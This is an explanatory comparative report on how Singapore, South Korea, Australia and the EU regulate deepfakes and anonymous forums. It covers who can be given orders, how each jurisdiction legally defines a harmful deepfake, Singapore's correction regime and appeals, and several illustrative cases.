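# How Singapore, South Korea, Australia and the EU regulate synthetic media and anonymous forums

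## Synthetic media, anonymous forums and who can be given an order

Governments deal with deepfakes and anonymous posting largely by giving orders to the person who posted something, the company whose service carries it, or the firms that connect users to that service. Singapore, South Korea, Australia and the European Union all have such powers, but they differ over who may give an order, what it can require and how far it reaches. Many of the services people use belong to companies abroad, which is a bigger difficulty for Singapore, South Korea and Australia than for the EU.

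By July 2026, a harasser overseas had spent two years threatening Renae Cheng, a Singaporean content creator, with rape and death and posting AI-generated TikTok videos in which a stranger kisses and gropes her, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026). The threats began after Cheng refused to pass on an acquaintance's contact details. She reported the videos to TikTok several times, but TikTok replied that they did not breach its guidelines. The videos were still online, and some of her relatives did not understand that they were fake.

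Cheng's earlier account, in MS News' *S'porean woman harassed for 2 years following business collaboration*, differs on one point: TikTok did take down individual posts but left the harasser's account running, so the material came back. The two versions may describe different videos. The first message came in August 2024, and the harasser opened close to ten accounts on Instagram and TikTok, making new ones when Cheng blocked her. Cheng, who believes from public profile information that the woman lives in the United Kingdom, had "practically no hope or expectations" of the local authorities.

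In July Cheng was preparing to go to the Online Safety Commission (OSC), the Singapore agency that opened on 29 June 2026 and can order platforms to act on a victim's complaint. But Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament on 7 July that such orders cover only access by users in Singapore, and that platforms decide under their own policies what everyone else can see (MDDI, 2026). If the harasser does live in Britain, she could still watch the videos there, and so could anyone she sent them to.

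### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Synthetic media means images, audio or video made or altered digitally, now mostly with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The word comes from an anonymous Reddit user who in 2017 made non-consensual pornography with open-source face-swapping software, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026).

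The narrower term matters because a deepfake usually has a victim, which other synthetic media may not. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) counted about 500 videos making false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than 3 million views in total. If a presenter's face is invented, no one can complain that it is theirs. The junior minister Rahayu Mahzam (2025) told Parliament in *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam* that the OSC acts only on reports. Such videos therefore fall under other laws, mainly those on false statements.

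Cheng's videos are plainly deepfakes, but Singapore's system had its own gap in covering them. The Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex* lists five kinds of harm in force from the commission's opening day and eight to follow. "Inauthentic material abuse", the category written with deepfakes in mind, is among the eight. In July, a complainant in Cheng's position had to fit the videos under harassment, stalking or intimate image abuse.

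### Kinds of anonymity

An anonymous forum is an online space, such as a message board, chat group or channel, where people post without giving a verified identity. It can be public or private, and its users vary in how anonymous they are.

With full anonymity, the poster has no account and the site labels the message "anonymous". *Virtues and Perils of Anonymity*, a law journal article, distinguishes this from pseudonymity, a weaker form. If the site keeps no logs, it has no information to hand over when ordered to name the poster.

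A pseudonym hides the poster from the public, but the service may hold an email address, a phone number or login records. Ordinary social media accounts mostly work this way. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), a case about reader comments on a news site, the European Court of Human Rights observed that the provider is sometimes the only party able to identify a pseudonymous user, according to the case-law database Lexploria. For an account tied to a verified identity, the service has checked an official document or comparable proof, though the displayed name can still be invented.

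These kinds overlap. *Anonymity and identity shielding*, from Australia's regulator eSafety, separates fictional identities (a false name, an avatar, a fake profile) from technical masking, such as using a virtual private network (VPN) to hide a user's location and device address. Someone who uses both, with a throwaway email address, has a pseudonym that the service may be unable to trace. eSafety also lists legitimate reasons for hiding one's identity, such as controlling who collects and keeps personal data, so a rule that removes anonymity for harassers also removes it for other people.

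Anonymity can leave a victim with no one to sue. The Business Times' *I've been deepfaked* (2025) is a victim's account of getting the content taken off TikTok but having no one to hold accountable without the poster's identity. Singapore's new law is meant to help with this. The OSC can require platforms to provide the names or verified contact details of suspected perpetrators and can pass them to the victim, according to MinLaw's *The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act*.

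### From the poster to the access provider

A deepfake reaches its viewers through individuals and companies who can each intervene in a different way. Singapore Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025), which became the 2025 Act, covers many of them in one place, so it is a convenient guide.

The poster is whoever makes the material available, which under the bill includes someone who only posts a link. Posters can delete their uploads or publish a victim's reply, but they cannot remove copies that others have saved. In November 2024, student-athletes at the Singapore Sports School made and circulated deepfake nude photos of fellow students, a case that Rahayu Mahzam raised in Parliament. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, copies kept resurfacing after the police had stepped in. The Commissioner of Online Safety, who heads the Singapore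 system, has the legal power to direct any individual anywhere in the world, but a stranger in another country has little reason to fear a Singapore fine.

An administrator runs a group, channel or forum on somebody else's service, for example by managing its members or deciding which posts stay. Administrators can remove a post, shut out a member or close the whole space, but they usually know the members only by their screen names. A social media firm that keeps a page on its own service counts as both the page's administrator and the provider.

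Platforms have the most precise control. They can hide a single post, group or account, and can do so only for users in one country, which is called geo-blocking. They also hold most of the identifying data that exists. But they cannot remove copies on another company's service, and they cannot read messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can decode.

Hosts store a site's data or keep it online, usually without choosing its content. They matter when a site's operator ignores every request. A host can take the whole site offline, but that is a crude response to one bad thread, and the operator can then move to another host in another country. The Singapore bill has no separate category for hosts or search engines, but it defines an online service broadly, as any service on or through which online activity can take place, so it arguably covers both.

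A search engine can remove a link from its results, which leaves the page online but makes it harder to find. According to Lexploria's summary of the *Delfi* judgment, the EU's highest court has held that a person's fundamental rights as a rule outweigh the search company's economic interests and the interests of other users.

App stores can stop offering an app, but people who have already installed it keep it, and the same service may open in a browser. Under the bill, an order to stop offering an app can only target one that people use exclusively to reach the offending service.

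The last party that can be given an order is the access provider, the company that sells the internet connection. It can stop its customers from reaching a site, which is called access blocking. A government can always find its access providers, because they operate on its territory. But access providers generally cannot block a single post on an encrypted website, so a block also cuts off the site's lawful content, and anyone with a VPN can get around it. Rahayu Mahzam told Parliament that orders to access providers and app stores needed careful consideration because they affect every user in Singapore.

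A small state can therefore most easily give orders to the companies with the least precise tools for restricting content. The people and firms that could remove a specific video are often abroad or unidentified.

The number of parties involved also makes work for victims. AsiaOne found in July 2026 that they had to fill in separate forms to get content removed, seek compensation and identify an anonymous poster. The OSC's website listed 20 platforms, each with its own reporting format, and a police report required another form. One 25-year-old said a victim dealing with ten platforms is "basically forced to become a lawyer within a week".

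### What an order can require

A correction order, called a correction direction in Singapore, leaves the post up and attaches a notice that it contains a false statement. Labels are milder, and may mark an item as AI-generated or, in the Singapore bill, warn visitors that a forum has already been the subject of official orders. A removal order, whatever its local name, requires someone to take material down or cut off access to it. Other orders target the person behind the material by restricting an account or making a service disclose who holds it. Blocking is the most severe measure and closes off a whole site to users in one country.

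For Cheng, restricting the account could matter more than removing any single video. Under the bill, the Commissioner can order a platform to disable an account only if its owner is a Singapore citizen, permanent resident or entity, or is physically in Singapore. For an account like the one Cheng describes, the platform would instead have to stop it from interacting with users in Singapore. The Commissioner can extend that restriction for up to two years to new accounts that the platform knows, or ought to know, belong to the same person, but only on services that the government has named in regulations. How well this works against someone who keeps opening accounts will depend on how hard the platform looks for new ones.

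### What a small market can demand

Singapore has about 6 million people, Australia about 28 million, South Korea about 52 million and the EU about 450 million. "Smaller" in this comparison refers to bargaining power. South Korea is a partial exception because domestic companies such as Naver and Kakao run some of its most popular services. Its government has strong control over those services but much less over a foreign messaging service such as Telegram.

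The EU can ask for more of platforms because no large platform wants to lose access to its market. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, more than the combined populations of Singapore and Australia. These services must assess their systemic risks every year, take measures against them and undergo independent audits. *Beyond damage control* (2026), by the Singapore women's rights group AWARE, describes these duties and urges Singapore to adopt similar ones.

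Singapore's position looks weak beside this. *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* (Koh, 2026) lists six social media services under the country's online safety code, of which only HardwareZone is local. The others are Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok. A company that defies the OSC faces a fine of up to S$500,000, plus up to S$50,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. A firm with US$200 billion in yearly revenue, roughly Meta's size, takes in S$500,000 in about a minute. A nationwide block is the larger threat, but the government also has a reason to avoid it, because its own citizens would lose the service.

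Yet large platforms often do comply. *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill* (Việt Nam News) cites a 2025 study by Singapore's media regulator, which found that platforms took about five days or more to act on valid reports. Once the OSC opened, cases could move faster. *Online safety watchdog orders removal of TikTok post* (Koh, 2026) describes an order issued one day after a complaint. *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (Sardar, 2026) also reports that more than nine in ten of the cases the OSC referred to platforms were resolved. That is a good rate, but it comes from companies with staff, offices and a reputation to protect, so it is a poor guide to how an anonymous board with no known operator would respond.

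### Who decides

The four systems also differ in who makes the decision. Singapore divides that power among three main statutes: the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 (OCHA) and the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 (OSRAA), under which the OSC works. South Korea relies chiefly on its main internet statute, the Network Act, which has covered false or manipulated information since 7 July 2026.

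| | Who decides | Main statutes | Where an appeal goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A minister on false statements; the Commissioner of Online Safety on victims' complaints; police and other officers on suspected crime | POFMA, OSRAA, OCHA | POFMA: the minister, then the High Court. OSRAA: the Commissioner, then an appeal committee. OCHA: a reviewing tribunal |
| South Korea | The media regulator and a content review commission; election commissions on campaign material | Network Act, Public Official Election Act | Administrative courts |
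| Australia | The eSafety Commissioner | Online Safety Act 2021 | Internal review, then the Administrative Review Tribunal |
| EU | Platforms on individual posts; national regulators and the European Commission on platforms' compliance | DSA, AI Act | Users: the platform, a dispute body or a court. Platforms: national courts or the EU's General Court |

The right of appeal protects a poster less than the last column might suggest. Under the Singapore bill, the Commissioner can give a direction without hearing anyone first. A request to reconsider the direction does not normally suspend it, so the material stays down while the request is considered.

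## What the law counts as a harmful deepfake

Most legal definitions of a harmful deepfake in the four systems use either a deception test or a consent test. Under a deception test, a deepfake is harmful because it makes people believe something untrue about the victim. Under a consent test, it is harmful because someone used the victim's face or body without permission, even if nobody was fooled. A "made with AI" label can remove the deception but does not supply consent, so a labelled deepfake may be harmless under one law and criminal under another.

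### Singapore's four elements

Section 16 of OSRAA defines "inauthentic material abuse", the deepfake category that had yet to take effect when the OSC opened. *Section 16 — Inauthentic material abuse* (2025), the copy in the legal database LawPlayer, shows that the Act as passed kept the bill's wording. A complaint must satisfy all four elements of the definition.

The material must be audio or visual, and someone must have altered or generated it "using digital means". Generative AI is only one example of such means, so a face swap done by hand in an image editor also counts. A genuine clip with a false caption does not count, because nobody has altered the clip.

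The material must also be a false or misleading depiction of the victim's words, actions or conduct. The depiction can be implied, and the victim need not appear in it.

The fake must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the victim said or did the thing shown. The Act's example of a fake that fails this test is a photograph of someone on a stage with a text bubble of invented words added.

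The last element is harm. A reasonable person must conclude that the material would probably harass, alarm, distress or humiliate the victim "because it is false or misleading". A flattering fake falls outside the section, and so, arguably, does one that hurts because it is insulting rather than because anyone might believe it. The victim of an insulting fake like this would have to rely on section 9 (online harassment), which covers threatening, abusive, insulting, sexual or indecent material and does not require falsity.

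Asked in Parliament whether a poster must intend to mislead, Mahzam (2025), in *Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, replied that the OSC would apply objective standards and that a fake could meet the definition without any such intent. A fake posted as a joke can therefore qualify. According to Tong (2025), in *Closing Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, the OSC and the courts can and should take ministers' statements in the debate into account when they interpret the Act.

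Section 16 also does not mention consent, which matters only if the victim sues. Section 86 in LawPlayer (2025), which creates the right to sue, gives the poster a defence if they had reasonable grounds to believe the victim had agreed, or if their conduct was reasonable.

### Impersonation and intimate images

Two neighbouring sections cover wrongs that people often call deepfakes. Online impersonation (section 15) occurs when one person pretends to be another without consent, in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the victim was the one acting online. A fake account that uses only the victim's real photographs is impersonation rather than inauthentic material, because only the poster's identity is false. If a gossip page posts a fabricated video of the victim under the page's own name, the video is inauthentic material but the post is not impersonation. A fraudster who opens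 an account in a celebrity's name and posts appeals in a cloned voice could fall under both. Impersonation is also on the Singapore Ministry of Law's list of harms that the OSC will take up later.

Section 13, on intimate image abuse, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers sharing an image of someone's genital or anal region, of a woman's breasts, or of a person doing a private act, if the person shown did not consent and a reasonable person would conclude that they were likely to suffer harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation. The section also covers wholly generated pictures. The Act includes any image "altered or generated by any means", and one of its illustrations is a realistic AI-made recording of a sexual act that never took place (LawPlayer, *Section 13 — Intimate image abuse*, 2025). Mahzam gave Parliament the example of someone who uses an app to turn a clothed photograph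 of another person into a nude and posts it.

The section excludes only images that no reasonable person would believe depict the victim. It gives as an example a victim's face pasted onto a cartoon of a sexual act, which is not an intimate image, though posting it may still be harassment.

Renae Cheng's videos, in which a stranger kisses and gropes her, are hard to classify under the Act. If she is clothed in them, they could count as intimate images only by showing a private act, and the closest match on the Act's list is a sexual act "not of a kind ordinarily done in public". People do kiss in public, so the kissing may not qualify. Groping is a stronger case, but an official could reasonably hesitate. Harassment would be the safer category, because material can be "sexual or indecent" without nudity, though it is slower. Rahayu Mahzam explained when opening the debate that victims of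 intimate image abuse can go directly to the OSC, while victims of harassment must first report to the platform and give it 24 hours.

### Sexual images in Australia and South Korea

Australia has no counterpart to Singapore's section 16. An Australian adult targeted by a non-sexual fake has to use the general rules on serious online abuse, which require that the material was likely meant to cause serious harm. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that neither Australian nor British online safety law directly prohibits inauthentic material abuse, and suggests that Singapore's wider scope may reflect a more conservative culture. That explanation looks weak because Denmark, which is not usually considered conservative, is preparing a law that is wider still in some respects.

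Australia's rules on sexual images began with a 2018 amending Act, which set up a complaints system and civil penalties for posting an intimate image or threatening to (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022). The Online Safety Act 2021 kept this system. Under the 2021 Act, an image is intimate if it depicts, "or appears to depict", a person's genital or anal area, breasts or private activity in circumstances where one would expect privacy, whether or not the image has been altered. The Act does not use Singapore's word "generated", but "appears to depict" seems broad enough to cover an image made entirely by AI.

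The Australian definition also includes an image of a person without the religious or cultural clothing that they always wear in public. A fake that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf can therefore count as an intimate image. Singapore's section 13 has no equivalent.

Alongside Australia's civil rules, the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024) makes it a federal crime to transmit sexual material of an adult while knowing that the adult does not consent, or being reckless about whether they do. Recklessness includes not thinking about consent at all. The offence covers both genuine material and material "created, or altered in any way, using technology". The prosecution need not prove that anyone believed the image was real or that it caused harm. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made the material.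 Someone who makes such an image but never sends it does not commit this offence.

South Korea punishes making sexual deepfakes as well as sharing them. Article 14-2 of its special statute on sexual crimes applies to anyone who, against a person's will, edits, combines or processes photographs, video or audio of that person's face, body or voice into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. Until October 2024, the offence also required an intention to distribute the result. The article's title refers to "false" video, but its text does not require deception.

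The Korean text is less clear than the Singaporean or Australian text about fakes made without source material, because it is written for cases where someone processes existing material of a person. If a user types a celebrity's name into an image generator without supplying a photograph, a defence lawyer could argue that the user processed nothing. Non-sexual fakes fall under other Korean laws, on elections and on false or manipulated information.

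### The EU's two definitions and Denmark's bill

EU law has two definitions with different purposes. Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This definition covers a wider range of subjects than any other here, so even a fake picture of a burning building qualifies. It does not require a victim or any harm. The Act uses it to decide which content needs a label, so meeting the definition does not make a video unlawful.

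Article 5 of EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise producing, manipulating or altering images or video so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making the result accessible to the public, without the person's consent and where serious harm is likely. Member states must write the directive into national law by 14 June 2027.

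The EU directive's offence covers fabricated images only if they show sexual activity, although for genuine images the same article also covers "the intimate parts of a person". Images from "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, may show no sexual activity, so a country that copied the directive word for word could leave them uncovered. The directive sets minimum rules, however, so countries may go further.

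Neither text makes a non-sexual deepfake illegal. The DSA does not either, because its definition of illegal content depends on other EU laws and on national law. The Danish bill would create such a national law. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes it as a legal basis for using the DSA's procedures against imitations of people who have not authorised them.

Denmark has not yet brought the protection into force, although news reports have often treated it as nearly done. The 2025 draft, in the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), set a start date of 31 March 2026. By January 2026, EPRS expected it to start in July. In June, four months after the European Commission sent comments, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the EU intellectual property advice service IP Helpdesk, still described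 it as a proposal. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

The Danish bill prohibits sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without their consent, and the protection lasts for 50 years after death. The imitation need not be sexual, and no proof of distress is required. The 2025 draft protected everyone, including foreign nationals. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) describes an additional right for performers over imitations of their performances, limited to citizens and residents of the European Economic Area. As in Singapore, the rules have a territorial limit. When the parties reached their political agreement, the Danish Ministry of Culture noted that the rules apply only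 in Denmark and that a platform could leave the material up for viewers elsewhere.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the wording of each definition to five posts. Courts could read some of the wording differently, and a post outside one definition may still break another law.

| Definition | Rests on | Realistic non-sexual fake with a prominent AI label | Nude of a real person, labelled as AI | Convincing satire, no label | Car with a swapped number plate | Wholly invented adult |
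|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, section 16 (not in force at the OSC's launch) | Deception | No | No | Yes, if likely to cause distress | Yes | No |
| Singapore, section 15 (not in force at the OSC's launch) | Deception and lack of consent | Probably not | Probably not | Only if viewers would think the victim posted it | No | No |
| Singapore, section 13 | Consent, with a limit for unbelievable images | No | Unclear, probably yes | Only if intimate | No | No |
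| Australia, 2021 Act and 2024 offence | Consent | No | Yes | Only if sexual or intimate | No | No |
| South Korea, Article 14-2 | Consent | No | Yes | Only if sexual | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if AI made the change | Only if it resembles a real place, object or event |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Consent, with a false appearance | No | Only if it shows sexual activity | Only if sexual | No | No |
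| Denmark's bill | Consent | Probably yes | Probably yes | No, unless dangerous misinformation | No | No |

Singapore's Act deals with labelled fakes in two illustrations. If someone posts a fake video with a prominent notice that it was made with generative AI, the material is not realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and the complaint fails. This gives people who make fakes a good reason to label them, but it also leaves the victim without a remedy under section 16, however many people watch the video.

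Both illustrations place the notice on the material itself, so a hashtag in the caption may not be enough. Section 16 applies to each communication of the material, so a second person who crops out the notice and reposts the video can commit inauthentic material abuse even though the original poster did not.

The AI Act's definition of a deep fake makes sense only if the same post is judged without its label. Read literally, the definition excludes a clearly labelled fake, because it no longer "falsely" appears authentic. On that reading, the duty to label deep fakes would disappear as soon as anyone complied with it.

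Australian and Korean law are clearest on nude deepfakes labelled as fake, because neither requires anyone to believe the image. An Australian defendant could argue, under an exception in the 2024 Act, that a reasonable person would find the transmission acceptable. The defendant would have to point to some evidence for this, and a label does little to make the image acceptable to the woman in it.

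In Singapore, section 16 doesn't cover a labelled deepfake, but it is less clear whether section 13 does, because it has no illustration about labels. The answer depends largely on its exclusion for images that no reasonable person would believe "depicts that person". If depicting someone means showing their likeness, a labelled nude still depicts the victim and the section applies. The cartoon illustration suggests otherwise, because its result rests on the fact that nobody would believe the victim "was performing the sexual act". If the test is whether people would believe the event happened, a clearly labelled image would be excluded too.

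The likeness reading seems better because section 13 is about consent and Parliament gave examples of labels only in section 16. The OSC needs only a reason to suspect abuse to act, so doubts about the wording need not stop it. If the stricter reading prevailed, the victim could still complain of harassment, but the 24-hour wait would apply.

**Satire.** Singapore and Denmark treat satire in nearly opposite ways. Singapore's section 15 excludes parody, satire or commentary that no reasonable person would believe the victim had made, and gives the example of a comedian impersonating a public figure. Section 16 does not mention satire. A clip that convinces viewers and humiliates its target meets the definition, whatever its maker intended.

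The satirist then depends on the OSC's discretion. The commission can consider whether the conduct was reasonable and whether an order would be contrary to the public interest. Members of Parliament asked for a "fair comment" exception to online harassment, but Mahzam rejected it, arguing that it would automatically prevent the OSC from acting. The same reasoning would apply to satire, because the government prefers to let officials weigh factors like these rather than give speakers a rule they can rely on.

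Denmark's bill, by contrast, in principle excludes caricature, satire, parody and pastiche. Because the bill covers only realistic imitations, the exclusion matters most for satire that people might believe. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), satire, parody and political or social criticism remain lawful unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others.

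That limit concerned Justitia, a Danish civil liberties think tank, which warned that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation" and that this could leave satirists and critics of those in power unsure whether their work is legal. *Spørgsmål 29*, a written question in the Danish parliament (Folketinget), raised the concern with the minister and asked whether the government had documented any case in which deepfakes had threatened Danish democracy.

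Someone turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that seeing her face manipulated felt like a violation, even though such a video may end with the word "satire" or appear on a satire page. Courts would have to decide whether a video is satire or only uses the word as an excuse, which she conceded would be difficult. In Singapore, a notice at the end of a clip would probably not count as prominent, since many viewers would have stopped watching by then.

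Singapore's Act gives the example of someone who photographs a car, makes an image of it driving into a pedestrian, and replaces the number plate with another person's. The image does not include that person's face, body or voice, but it implies that they were driving. Section 16 of the Act covers this. The Danish bill would not, because a number plate is not part of a person's appearance, and the sexual-image laws do not apply. The example is the strongest argument for a deception test, because a fake accusation can ruin someone without using their likeness, and a rule requiring consent to use a likeness would not protect them.

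**Invented people.** Definitions that require a real victim do not cover deepfakes of invented people. Australia's 2024 offence requires "material of another person" and knowledge or recklessness about that person's consent. An invented person can neither give nor refuse consent. The Australian Human Rights Commission's submission on the bill, *Criminalising deepfake sexual material*, also defines a deepfake as an edited photo, video or sound file "of a real person". The invented presenters in the TikTok videos about Singapore and Malaysia therefore fall outside every definition in the table except possibly the AI Act's, if the videos show real places or events.

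Children are a partial exception. Singapore's section 14, on image-based child abuse, covers generated images of a person who appears, or is implied, to be under 16. But the OSC acts only on reports made by or for a victim, so the police are more likely than the OSC to handle cases where the child does not exist.

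## Singapore's orders to correct false statements

POFMA, an older Singapore law, does not depend on there being a victim, whereas nobody can complain to the OSC about a deepfake of a person who does not exist. Since October 2019, POFMA has let ministers order corrections to false factual claims that people in Singapore can see online. The usual order, a correction direction, works reasonably well on a named publisher with regular readers. When anonymous YouTube channels posted AI-generated videos about Singapore's prime minister in January 2026, ministers chose not to issue one.

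### The two conditions

According to the Ministry of Law's *How the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act Applies*, a minister can use POFMA only if a false statement of fact has reached people in Singapore and acting on it is in the public interest.

Under the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (POFMA; Singapore Statutes Online, 2019), a "statement" can consist of words, numbers, still or moving images, sound or any mix of these, so a deepfake counts even without a caption. It is a statement of fact if a reasonable person would take it as a representation of fact, and it is false if it is false or misleading "whether wholly or in part", alone or in context. A genuine clip with a false caption, which falls outside OSRAA's deepfake category, can therefore be a false statement under POFMA. One viewer in Singapore is enough for a statement to count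 as communicated there, and the online locations covered include chatrooms and forums.

An AI label also matters less here than under OSRAA. If an artificial newsreader announces that the prime minister is about to resign, the label applies only to the newsreader, and the claim can still be a false statement of fact.

The public-interest condition is easy to satisfy. The minister need only be of the opinion that an order is in the public interest, meaning that it is "necessary or expedient" for a purpose such as protecting national security, public health or relations with other countries, or preventing influence on an election, hatred between groups or a fall in public confidence in the government. The law's list of purposes is not exhaustive.

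The poster's state of mind is irrelevant to an order. Someone who shares a false video in good faith can receive one.

### From the minister to the poster

Any minister can decide to issue an order, though it is usually the one responsible for the subject. The POFMA Office's *Media Centre* lists orders between September 2025 and March 2026 from ministers for law, home affairs, digital development, culture, and social and family development. The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which administers the Act and must carry out the instruction.

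The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Regulations 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online) require an order to identify where the statement appeared and explain the basis for finding it false. The order must also state that the minister believes issuing it is in the public interest, but it does not have to explain why.

The office can deliver an order to someone whose name it does not know. It can send a message to the poster's account, leave the order as a comment on the poster's page or, if nobody can find or otherwise reach the poster, publish a notice in the Government Gazette. The order then legally binds the poster, but the courts can hardly fine or imprison someone the police cannot identify.

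### The instruments

The counts in this table come from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). They cover 92 cases, and one case can produce several orders.

| Instrument | Who receives it | What it requires | Number to 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The person who posted the statement | Publish a notice that the statement is false, or give the facts | 146 |
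| Stop communication direction | The person who posted the statement | Make the statement unavailable in Singapore | 0 |
| Targeted correction direction | The platform that carried the post | Show a notice to users in Singapore who open the post | 39 |
| Disabling direction | The platform that carried the post | Hide the post from users in Singapore | 0 |
| General correction direction | Listed platforms, newspapers, broadcasters and telecoms firms | Carry a notice to the public at large | 5 |
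| Account restriction direction | Listed platforms | Stop a fake or automated account from reaching users in Singapore | 0 |
| Declaration of an online location | The owner of a site or page with repeated falsehoods | Warn visitors, if the minister requires it, and forgo income from the site | 27 locations |
| Access blocking order | Internet access providers | Block a site in Singapore | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform that controls access to a declared location | Close off that location to users in Singapore | 3 |

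A correction direction can require the poster to put the notice beside every copy of the statement they have posted, and beside any "substantially similar" statement. A minister can order a correction even if the statement is no longer online. The poster pays the cost of complying. An individual who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both, and an organisation faces a fine of up to S$500,000.

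The notice may also have to appear in print. In March 2026 the office ordered The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, to publish a correction in *The Straits Times*, the main English-language newspaper. MDDI told Parliament that the site had a history of falsehoods and that the facts needed to reach people who were not online.

A targeted correction direction goes to the platform instead of the poster. The regulations list larger services that have extra duties. The original list included Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and the local forum HardwareZone. A minister can make these services put the correction notice on identical copies of the post and send it to users in Singapore who have already seen the original. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. Both maximums are double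 those for defying the OSC.

If a poster or platform disobeys a direction and the statement is still online, the minister can have the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media regulator, order internet access providers to block the site.

A minister can issue a declaration against a site or page that has carried at least three different statements subject to directions, at least three of which first appeared there in the previous six months. The declaration lasts up to two years and is mainly meant to cut off the site's income. Advertising firms must take reasonable steps to keep paid content off the site, and anyone who earns money from running it can be jailed for up to three years. If the site ignores the rules, the minister can have it blocked.

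POFMA also makes it a crime to spread a false statement while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is false and likely to harm one of the public interests. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender used a bot, or an account that misrepresents who holds it, to speed up the spread. The higher sentence is hardest to impose on people who hide their identity, because the prosecution has to identify the offender.

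### Appeals

A person who wants a direction changed or cancelled must first apply to the minister who ordered it. If the minister does not reply within two working days, the application counts as refused. The person can go to the High Court only after a refusal.

The court can set aside a correction direction on three grounds: the person did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The Act does not let the court set aside a direction on appeal on the ground that the correction was unnecessary or that the minister misjudged the public interest. The direction stays in force during the appeal unless the person shows an arguable case of technical impossibility and the court suspends it.

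This procedure probably requires anonymous posters to reveal their identities to the government in order to argue that a post was true. The regulations require an application to the minister to include the applicant's name and address, unless it is on the official form, which presumably asks for the same details.

### What happens to those who refuse

Most cases that attract attention involve someone who refuses to publish the correction notice. The government's next step depends largely on where that person is and who controls the page.

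The American comedian Sammy Obeid was due to perform in Singapore on 31 August 2025. Four days earlier, he posted on Facebook, Instagram and X that IMDA had demanded several rounds of edits to his material, including removing all references to Israel, Palestine and Gaza, and had then rejected the script.

MDDI's *Issuance Of Correction Direction Under The Protection From Online Falsehoods And Manipulation* (2025) gives a different account, in which IMDA never discussed the script with Obeid or his representatives. His local representative applied for a licence on 15 August, ten working days before the show, although the rules required 40 working days. IMDA told the representative on 19 August that the application was too late, and repeated this on 25 August after an appeal.

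On 1 September Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, ordered a correction. Her ministry said the claims damaged trust in IMDA's licensing and could inflame feelings about Gaza. IMDA is an agency of the same ministry, so Teo was ruling on a complaint about her own officials. The dates she gave are specific enough to check, which counts in her favour. But the ministry also acknowledged that some claims rested on a recording of a private conversation, though it said IMDA had taken no part in it. Someone else may have told Obeid that the edits were necessary, and he may have believed it, but that would not have protected him from the order under POFMA.

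Obeid did not add the notices. On 4 September, eight days after the posts appeared, Teo had the POFMA Office send targeted correction directions to Meta and X, as MDDI's *Minister for Digital Development and Information Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted* (2025) describes. The two companies had to show the notices to every user in Singapore who had opened the posts or would do so later, but the directions did not require them to remove the posts.

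This method works only for posts on someone else's platform, because nobody but the publisher can add a notice to the publisher's own website. MalaysiaNow, a Malaysian news site, published an article on 9 November 2025 about the treatment of Pannir Selvam Pranthaman, a Malaysian whom Singapore had sentenced to death. The site received a correction direction on 15 November and publicly rejected it. On 17 November Teo directed IMDA to have the whole website blocked, according to MDDI. Edwin Tong, the law minister, separately sent directions to Meta, LinkedIn and X about MalaysiaNow's posts linking to the article.

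Because the 15th was a Saturday, under the 2019 regulations the ministry would have treated an application to cancel the direction as arriving on Monday the 17th, and the minister would have had until Wednesday to answer. The government therefore blocked MalaysiaNow before the site could have completed the first stage of an appeal. The block was lawful because an appeal does not suspend a direction, but a publisher contesting a direction had to display the notice in the meantime or lose its readers in Singapore.

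The block also defeated the government's stated purpose for correction notices. MDDI said the notice would let readers see both versions and judge for themselves. After the block, readers in Singapore could not open either version on MalaysiaNow's site without a VPN, and the posts with notices on Facebook, LinkedIn and X linked to a blocked page.

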